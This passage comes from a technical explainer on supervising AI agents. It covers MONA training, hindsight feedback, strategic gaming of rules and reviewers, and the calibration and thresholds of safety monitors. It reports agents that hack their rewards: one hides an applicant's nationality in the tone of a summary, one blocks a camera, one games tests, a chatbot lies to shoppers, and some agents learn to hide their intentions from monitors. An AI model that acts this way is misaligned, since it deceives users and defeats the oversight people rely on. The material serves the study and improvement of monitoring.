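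The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 while hardly ever triggering the monitor. It had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh applicant, it described a tiny gap between income and expenses as a good sign. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it warned that the same gap left "very little disposable income". Switching nationalities sharply lowered the ordinary agent's score, while the MONA agent's stayed at about 0.4.

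The agent might have hidden what it was doing even without the monitor's penalty. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still hid nationality in the tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began. Leaving a monitor out of the reward therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will be open about its reasons.

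In the third experiment, an agent pushed boxes around a small grid and earned a point for each one it dropped into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the run after the first box, but the agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. In the published results for one version of this experiment, the ordinary agent used this trick 91.5% of the time and did what the designers intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never used the trick and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

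In that version, the MONA agent's overseer was unrealistically good because the approval scores came from a program that could already do the task properly. When the researchers added errors to the scores, the agent had to take more future rewards into account to do the task well, which also made it more likely to block the camera.

### What it costs

MONA agents will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary ones, because they aren't trained to maximise total reward. This was an advantage in the coding experiment, where the reward measure was faulty. But a MONA agent would probably never learn a move like AlphaGo's, which no human overseer would have approved in advance.

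How much this matters depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if approval perfectly reflects how well the best strategy would do from each point onward. If approval instead reflects how well a particular expert would do, the agent does at least as well as that expert. Real overseers are much less reliable. The experts who chose between pairs of research ideas, for example, did no better than chance. An agent trained on their approval would learn to propose research that sounds promising, whether or not it is.

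Overseers can judge small steps more accurately, so the researchers recommend making each step no larger than overseers can evaluate well. MONA can't prevent a hack that fits inside one step, such as a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers don't trust the monitor to catch them all.

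### From foresight to outcomes

Overseers might try to improve their approval scores by finding out what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of producing the scores, here in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer scores an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help them finish the task themselves | Rules out strategies they couldn't carry out |
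| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Rules out strategies they don't understand |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulation and scores the result | The agent may steer them into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulation |
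| Lets the agent finish the task for real | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases. To test a method further down the list, they changed the loan experiment so that a separate, unchanging copy of the model read each summary and made a decision. The approval score depended on whether that decision was right. The hack soon returned, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy towards the answer that nationality predicted.

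This creates a problem for monitors that learn from past results, as the version of GPT-4.1 trained on research outcomes did. *Future-as-Label* (2026) argues for such training in general, because outcomes add new information, while a model that grades the same text again can pass on its own biases. But a monitor trained on loan outcomes might learn that a certain tone leads to correct decisions, and then reward that tone. Outcome data can make a monitor better at deciding what to allow but riskier to use as a source of reward.

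In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal overseer in the box-pushing task with one that had to learn. One small model estimated the chance of intended behaviour, another estimated the chance of hacking, and the approval score was the difference between the two estimates. With the best version, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

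That result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent failed at nearly everything, so it had little opportunity to hack. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. The overseer had also learned from examples of the hack, so the experiment didn't test MONA's main claimed benefit, which is preventing hacks that nobody knows to look for.

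### Feedback in hindsight

A good argument for showing overseers the consequences is that, if reward depends on what they expect to happen, an agent can get more of it by making them too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advised shoppers. Only the chatbots could see each product's features. As the chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, shoppers' satisfaction rose but the real value of their choices fell. One chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two models had 8K screens, when none did.

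Their alternative is *hindsight simulation*. Before the evaluator gives a rating, a model simulates what the shopper buys and whether it meets their needs. Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings, both from a language model playing the shopper. They tested the two chatbots on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
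|---|---|---|
| Shopper's rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A shopper who bought nothing scored 0 for value, so people advised by the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. The ratings they gave right after the chat did not reflect this. An overseer who approves plans because they sound good could be misled in the same way, and training on that approval would make the problem worse.

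Farquhar and colleagues reply that telling people what they want to hear is a single-step hack, which developers can deal with in other ways, and that feedback based on outcomes encourages multi-step hacks. Each group's experiments support its own concern. The simulated outcome in the shop experiment was hard to corrupt because the chatbot couldn't change whether a television had an 8K screen, whereas the box-pushing agent could block the camera used to check its work.

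Hindsight therefore seems safest when the agent can't influence the evidence about what happened. It may be unnecessary when the overseer can check the facts in advance. Anyone with the product specifications could have caught the false claim about the televisions before the shopper bought one. Neither paper tests MONA against hindsight simulation.

### When plans adapt to the reviewer

The older studies of prediction mostly dealt with cases that couldn't change in response to the judge. A biopsy slide, for example, looks the same whatever the pathologist is looking for. Recht's argument for statistical rules also depends on future cases resembling past ones. Training an agent against a reviewer breaks that condition, because it changes the agent's plans until more of them pass review.

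*Performative Prediction* (2020) formalizes such situations. Using a rule θ changes the usual mix of cases and outcomes, D, into a new mix, D(θ), as people adapt to the rule. A bank that publishes its lending criteria will get applications that fit them. A test on old records measures the rule's error on D, which may be very different from the error on D(θ) that the bank will experience.

In the invented record of 1,000 deletions from earlier, the team blocked the 200 that had two or three warning signs, including 36 of the 50 harmful ones. Suppose training rewards the agent for getting past this rule. One warning sign is that the user didn't name the target, so the agent learns to put every branch name in a long message that the user approves without reading. With tricks like this, it gets all 200 deletions down to one sign without making any of them safer, and the rule no longer blocks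 the 36 harmful ones.

The rule now allows all 50 harmful deletions. The group with one sign has grown from 300 to 500 deletions, of which 45 are harmful, so its true rate of harm is 9% instead of the 3% in the old table. The team can see this because the deletions ran, so it blocks that group too. If the agent then learns to remove the last sign, all 1,000 deletions look the same, and the score can give only the base rate of harm, which is 5%.

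Adaptation can also be an improvement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes job applicants who respond to an employer's criteria by polishing their résumés from those who do more open-source programming, which may make them better at the job. A rule's designer has to know what causes good performance to tell which response the rule encourages. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) adds that a rule based on causes can become more accurate as people adapt, while one based only on correlations risks being gamed.

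A working backup prevents the harm from deleting a branch, whereas whether the agent created the branch is only correlated with harm. A rule that rewards backups therefore makes the agent's plans safer even if the agent creates backups only to satisfy the rule, as long as somebody checks that the backups can be restored.

### Do rules or reviewers suffer more?

Fixed rules seem more vulnerable than human judgment because a rule applies the same test every time, so an agent that finds one gap can use it indefinitely. The grader in the coding experiment scored tests one by one, so it could not penalize all ten for being identical. A person reading the whole plan would probably have noticed, and might also notice tricks that nobody had thought to write a rule against.

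But a holistic reviewer, unlike a rule that checks whether a backup exists, can be persuaded. An agent can reword a plan in many ways, and in the trial with data analysts, experts usually adopted the agent's preference without realising how much it had influenced them. AI reviewers can also miss obvious tricks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques that resembled human ones, with a language model scoring the resemblance. The trained model learned to repeat the same critique over and over, and its critique score rose while its score for getting the final answer right fell. The researchers solved this by telling the scoring model to check for repetition first, which is close to adding a fixed rule.

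Gaming a holistic monitor may also be harder to detect. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes a study in which monitors caught more hacking by coding agents when they could read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. Once the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, the agents could learn to hide their intentions and keep hacking. But according to *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), training against a monitor has produced both honest and concealed behaviour, depending partly on the size of the penalty and how far training lets the model drift from its starting point. If a monitor stops raising alarms after such training, the agent may have improved or may have learned to avoid detection.

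Keeping the criteria secret is an uncertain defence. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) cites research on the "price of opacity" when people have to work out a hidden rule, and other research that found revealing part of a rule made its decisions more accurate. An agent in training also gets a verdict on every attempt, so it could learn a reviewer's habits without being told them.

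These experiments used different agents and tasks, so they don't settle whether rules or people are easier to game. The information a reviewer uses probably matters more than whether the reviewer is a rule or a person. Rules that count words or accept the agent's own labels are easy to game, and so are people who rely on the agent's account of its plan. Both would be harder to game if they used facts the agent can't alter, such as the server's record of who created a branch.

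Developers can also keep at least one monitor out of training. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the bad behaviour that survives is the kind the monitor can't detect. A monitor that never contributed to the reward doesn't select for behaviour it can't detect, but the loan experiment shows that an agent can still learn to hide its reasons.

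## How to calibrate a monitor and set its threshold

Even a monitor that developers keep out of training has to turn each score into a decision to allow or block. Those decisions can be wrong because the scores are uninformative or the threshold is badly set. A bad threshold is much easier to fix, so it helps to measure the two problems separately.

### What the Brier score contains

The Brier score, introduced earlier, averages (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of harm and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. If the true chance of harm is q, a reviewer who states p can expect a penalty of

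q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The reviewer controls only the first term on the right, so exaggerating a risk or playing it down makes the expected score worse.

The score for a whole set of plans splits into three parts. Sort the plans into groups that received the same stated probability. In group k, nₖ is the number of plans, pₖ is the stated probability and oₖ is the share that did harm. N is the total number of plans and b is the base rate. Then

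Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

- calibration error = Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² / N
- discrimination = Σ nₖ(oₖ − b)² / N
- uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Discrimination here means how much the groups' rates of harm differ from the base rate, which is a different measure from the ranking score in earlier sections. Uncertainty depends only on how common harm is, so no reviewer can change it.

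A simpler measure, *expected calibration error* (ECE), is the average gap between stated and observed rates, Σ nₖ|pₖ − oₖ| / N. Real scores take many values, so researchers usually sort them into about ten bins, and the result depends partly on where the bins begin and end.

In the first section's example, the reviewer gave ten plans a 20% chance of harm, and two of them were harmful. The reviewer gave the other ninety plans a 1% chance, and one of them was harmful. The table compares this reviewer with two others who judged the same 100 plans.

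| Stated chances | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 1% | 0.0000 | 0.0032 | 0.0291 | 0.0259 | 0.001 |
| 90% and 1% | 0.0490 | 0.0032 | 0.0291 | 0.0749 | 0.071 |
| 3% for every plan | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0291 | 0.0291 | 0.000 |

The third reviewer can't tell one plan from another, yet has a perfect ECE and a Brier score close to the first reviewer's. When harm is rare, nearly all of a good Brier score comes from the uncertainty term, which depends only on the base rate. A Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for always stating the base rate.

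*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) provides a real example, using predictors of whether small coding agents would complete their tasks. For one agent on Python problems, a predictor based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words had an ECE of 0.002, but its ranking score was 0.52, about the same as guessing. A predictor based on the model's internal activity had a worse ECE, 0.040, but a much better ranking score, 0.78. The agent solved 35.6% of the problems, so always predicting 35.6% would give a Brier score of 0.229. The first predictor scored 0.230 and the second 0.179.

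### Correcting the probabilities

*Temperature scaling* makes a monitor's probabilities more or less extreme. It converts each probability p to log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), divides z by the same number T, called the temperature, and converts the result back to a probability. With T = 2, 99% becomes 91%, 90% becomes 75%, and 1% becomes 9%. The team chooses the T that best fits labelled cases it has set aside.

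Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't improve the ranking. It also can't move a score across 50%, so it can't turn the second reviewer's 90% into the correct 20%. *Platt scaling* can, because it multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. Multiplying that reviewer's log-odds by 0.46 and subtracting 2.39 gives probabilities of about 20% and 1%.

*NEXUS* (2026) describes a monitor that estimates the risk of an agent's plan. On 128 test cases, Platt scaling and isotonic regression both substantially reduced the monitor's expected calibration error. *NEXUS* uses Platt scaling because isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve, is more likely to overfit a small set of cases.

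Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities in the first place. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small agent work through simulated household tasks and state at every step how likely the attempt was to succeed. Part of its reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where c was the stated confidence and Y was 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. Four versions of this training cut ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054.

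Hathidara points out that much of that improvement came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. Always stating 5.7% would have given a Brier score of 0.054, no worse than the weakest of the four versions.

In the first three steps, the agent's ranking score rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, mainly because it became better at recognising which tasks it would fail. It was no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, though in a second environment it did improve at this in the early steps. An overseer could use such a signal to decide which tasks need supervision, but should be wary of using it to choose between two plans for the same task.

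### Perfect ranking, useless threshold

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to tell whether a proposed action broke a stated policy. They trained it on activity recorded while the model was judging actions, then used it while the model was choosing what to do next. The table shows results for one layer of each model. AUROC is the usual name for the ranking score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on permitted and prohibited actions.

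| Model | AUROC | Balanced accuracy, original threshold | Balanced accuracy, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.972 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.997 | 0.521 | 0.924 |

With the first two models, the probe ranked every prohibited action above every permitted one, but its balanced accuracy was 0.500, no better than chance. With a perfect ranking, that score is possible only if every action gets the same verdict. The scores had all shifted to one side of the threshold when the model's task changed. Chen and colleagues kept the same probe and chose a new threshold from 24 labelled examples, which fixed nearly all the errors on the other 96.

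The ranking probably wouldn't stay perfect in practice. On types of scenario the probe hadn't seen in training, the best AUROCs were 0.875, 0.840 and 0.756. An overseer can use a few dozen labelled cases to correct the threshold, but that won't fix a poor ranking.

Improving how a monitor ranks cases by risk can also worsen its calibration. *STARS* (2026), which scores the risk of an agent's calls to add-on skills, reports that settings which found more high-risk cases within a fixed amount of review could make calibration worse and thresholds less dependable.

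### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a false alarm costs F, a miss costs M, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a plan has probability p of doing harm, allowing it costs pM on average and blocking it costs (1 − p)F. Blocking is cheaper when

(1 − p)F < pM

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If allowing a harmful plan is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, the same threshold used earlier for overruling a rule. An overseer should then block many plans that are almost certainly harmless.

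*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general formula that also includes losses from correct decisions. For example, if a correct block delays the user as much as a false alarm does, the threshold becomes F/M, or exactly 1%.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. If a team records a miss as a loss of 100 and a correct block as a gain of 100 for the harm it prevented, it counts the same harm twice. This lowers the threshold to 1/201, about half what it should be. Elkan found an inconsistency in a well-known dataset of German loans, where refusing a good customer cost the bank 1 and refusing a bad one cost nothing, although the bank has the same amount of money either way.

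One threshold won't suit every plan, because mistakes do more harm in some plans than in others. In Elkan's credit-card example, refusing an honest purchase costs the bank $20 by annoying the customer, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving an honest one earns 2%. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $10 purchase if the chance of fraud is above about 40%, but a $1,000 purchase if it is above about 4%. Similarly, the threshold for blocking a plan should be much higher if the plan deletes a scratch file than if it deletes a customer database.

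The formula works only if p is a calibrated probability. Some classifiers rank cases well but give probabilities that are far too extreme. For these classifiers, Elkan recommends using labelled cases to find the raw score at which the true probability reaches the threshold.

Probabilities also need adjusting when harm is rarer in use than in testing. About half the cases in many test sets are harmful. The four moderation and safety datasets used by Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, range from 44% to 67%. If harmful and harmless actions each look the same as before and only the base rate changes from b to b′, then

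new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Suppose a monitor is well calibrated on a test set where half the actions are harmful, and a team then uses it where 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. An action that scores 99% now has a 9% chance of being harmful, and one that scores 50% has a 0.1% chance. To block actions with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, the team should block those that score above about 91%.

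### What the error rates mean when harm is rare

Anthropic's tests of its monitor, described earlier, found a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Suppose the monitor checks 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. That base rate is invented, but the rest is arithmetic:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Allowed | 2 | 9,950 | 9,952 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

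Only one block in six is correct, even though the monitor blocks just 0.4% of harmless actions. If 100 of 10,000 actions were harmful, about two-thirds of the blocks would be correct. If only one were harmful, about 2% would be. A user who knows only that most blocks are mistakes can't tell whether the monitor is poor or harmful actions are rare.

The monitor is still well worth having if a false alarm counts as 1 penalty point and a miss as 100. Its expected 1.7 misses and 40 false alarms add up to 210 points, compared with 1,000 for allowing everything. The fast first check alone, with a miss rate of 6.6% and a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, would total about 915 points. It would be better than the monitor only if a miss were as bad as about 780 false alarms.

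How much a false alarm disrupts a session depends on what happens next. In auto mode, it usually leads to one retry, according to Anthropic. If every false alarm ended the session instead, about a third of harmless sessions with 100 checked actions would end early, assuming false alarms are independent.

The range of 9% to 30% given earlier for the monitor's true miss rate is a 95% interval. It contains every rate, m, that would make 9 misses in 52 cases unsurprising, which means every m that satisfies

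|9/52 − m| ≤ 1.96 × √(m(1 − m) / 52)

In the example, the expected number of misses could therefore be from one to three. With ten times as many cases and the same share of misses, the range for that share would narrow to about 14% to 21%. These intervals account only for chance, not for any difference between the test cases and the harmful actions the monitor will have to detect in use.

Small test sets also make it hard to tell whether an update has helped. If a new version cut the true miss rate from 17% to 10%, a team would need to test each version on about 370 harmful cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would probably need fewer if it ran both versions on the same cases.

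### Thresholds with guarantees

A threshold may look good on past cases only by chance. Some methods allow for this by leaving a margin that depends on the number of cases.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a monitor that follows a model's output and raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a threshold. They counted false alarms over the whole output, since every extra step is another chance to raise one. To keep the false-alarm rate under a chosen limit on average, a team with n safe examples can use any threshold that produces k false alarms among them, provided that

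(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

With 100 safe examples and a 5% limit on the false alarm rate, k, the number of false alarms allowed among those examples, can be at most 4. This guarantee is an average over all the sets of examples the team might have collected, so an unlucky team could still exceed the limit. A stricter version, which keeps the rate under the limit for at least, say, 90% of those sets, would allow only 1 false alarm among the 100 examples.

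Both versions kept false alarms within their limits in tests on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations. How many harmful outputs the monitor caught depended on the score it used. It caught nearly all of them when the score came from a model trained for that task, but less than 80% in another test with a general-purpose safety model. A limit on false alarms doesn't limit misses. Schirmer and colleagues' method can limit misses instead, but false alarms may then rise. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies a similar method to agents that use tools, choosing a threshold from completed runs whose steps have been audited.

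Messoudi and Mansar instead limit the share of allowed items that are harmful. If a monitor's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, allowing only items that scored below 15% would keep this share below 15%. But calibration varied greatly between tasks. One model's ECE was 0.034 on a moderation dataset and 0.29 on a dataset for filtering scientific documents.

One study compared three ways of choosing a threshold, across 47 model-dataset pairings and six limits from 5% to 50%. Using the limit itself as the threshold broke the limit in 42% of the settings where it allowed anything. Choosing the most permissive threshold that met the limit on past cases broke it in 52%. This is about what one would expect, because the second method leaves little or no margin below the limit and so exceeds it about half the time.

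The third method, *Learn Then Test*, broke the limit in only 8%. It tries thresholds in an order fixed in advance and stops at the first one that fails. A threshold passes only if the harmful share among past allowed cases is low enough that, if the true share were above the limit, there would be at most a 10% chance of seeing a share that low. However, the method often finds no acceptable threshold, and the system then has to block everything. This happened in 129 of 282 settings, including 37 of 47 at the 5% limit.

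The method also needs a lot of data when harm is rare. Even if none of the past allowed cases was harmful, certifying a limit of 5% takes 45 cases, 1% takes 230, and 0.1% takes about 2,300. In the example of 10,000 actions, allowing everything would already meet a limit of 0.1%. A team would therefore need to check the outcomes of more than 2,300 allowed actions, and find no harm, before it could certify that the monitor was better than having no monitor.

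### When conditions change

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) shows what can happen when they don't. The experiment used DonkeyRail, a public tool that flags an email agent's reply if it closely resembles messages the agent has just read. Copied text can be a sign that the agent is passing on instructions that an attacker planted.

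At its normal threshold, DonkeyRail caught 11 of 19 harmful replies in which GPT-6 Luna passed on working instructions, but it also flagged 70 of the model's 192 legitimate replies. Most of those were quotations or reused templates that the user had asked for. Xiao then raised the threshold until DonkeyRail flagged none of 192 legitimate replies in a calibration set, but at that threshold it caught only 1 of the 19 harmful replies. On new requests with differently formatted messages, it flagged 15 of 192 replies (7.8%) by GPT-6 Luna. For a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, a threshold chosen in the same way flagged 69 of 192 (35.9%).

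Finding no false alarms among the 192 calibration replies would suggest a true rate below about 1.6% if the replies were independent, but they came from only 24 request templates, each used eight times. If replies to the same template tend to get the same verdict, the calibration set was closer to 24 independent cases, which would rule out only rates above about 12%. Bad luck in the choice of templates could then partly explain the 7.8%, but 35.9% is too high to explain this way. A team calibrating a monitor should count the different kinds of task in its calibration set, since a thousand near-identical deletions contain little more information than a few.

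No threshold would have made this tool reliable, because its scores hardly separated harmful replies from legitimate ones. With GPT-6 Luna, a harmful reply scored higher than a legitimate one only 64% of the time.

### A calibration procedure

1. Define the outcome before looking at any scores. For deletions, harm might mean that somebody had to restore data, or couldn't, within 30 days. Whether the user consented needs a separate label.

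2. Log the score before the action runs, along with the threshold and the versions of the agent and the monitor. A log of verdicts alone can't show how another threshold would have done. Calculate error rates by counting decisions at the threshold actually in use. Xiao found that DonkeyRail's published rates for 21 versions of the tool had been estimated by drawing lines between other thresholds. One version had a reported false-alarm rate of 50% and a real one of 1.5%.

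3. Plant known bad cases to measure the miss rate. Random checks of allowed actions find too few misses when harm is rare. In the example above, a team that audited 500 of the 9,952 allowed actions would have less than a one in ten chance of finding even one. The planted actions should never really run, and they should cover many kinds of harm. They also shouldn't count towards the base rate, since adding 200 of them to those 10,000 actions would raise the harmful share from 0.1% to about 2%.

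4. Run a random sample of blocked plans in isolation, such as in a sealed copy of the workspace. This supplies some of the outcomes that blocking hides. If the monitor blocked 1,000 plans and 80 of a random 100 turn out to be harmless, it probably raised about 800 false alarms. A person has to judge plans that can't be tested this way.

5. Compare the monitor with a simple rule that blocks the same number of plans, using the same cases. A large language model isn't always the better judge. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, built a model with 1.16 million trainable parameters to predict when a computer user would want help. Its ranking score was 7 percentage points higher than that of the best language model they tested, and it took about 11 milliseconds per event. Predicting harm may be different, but a team can find out only by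 making the comparison.

6. Recalibrate when the agent, its tools or its tasks change, and after any training that rewards the agent for getting past the monitor. Choose the new threshold on one set of fresh cases and test it on another. If only the base rate has changed, the odds formula is enough. If the ranking has become worse, the monitor needs better information or retraining, and until it has them a person should review any action that would be hard to undo.
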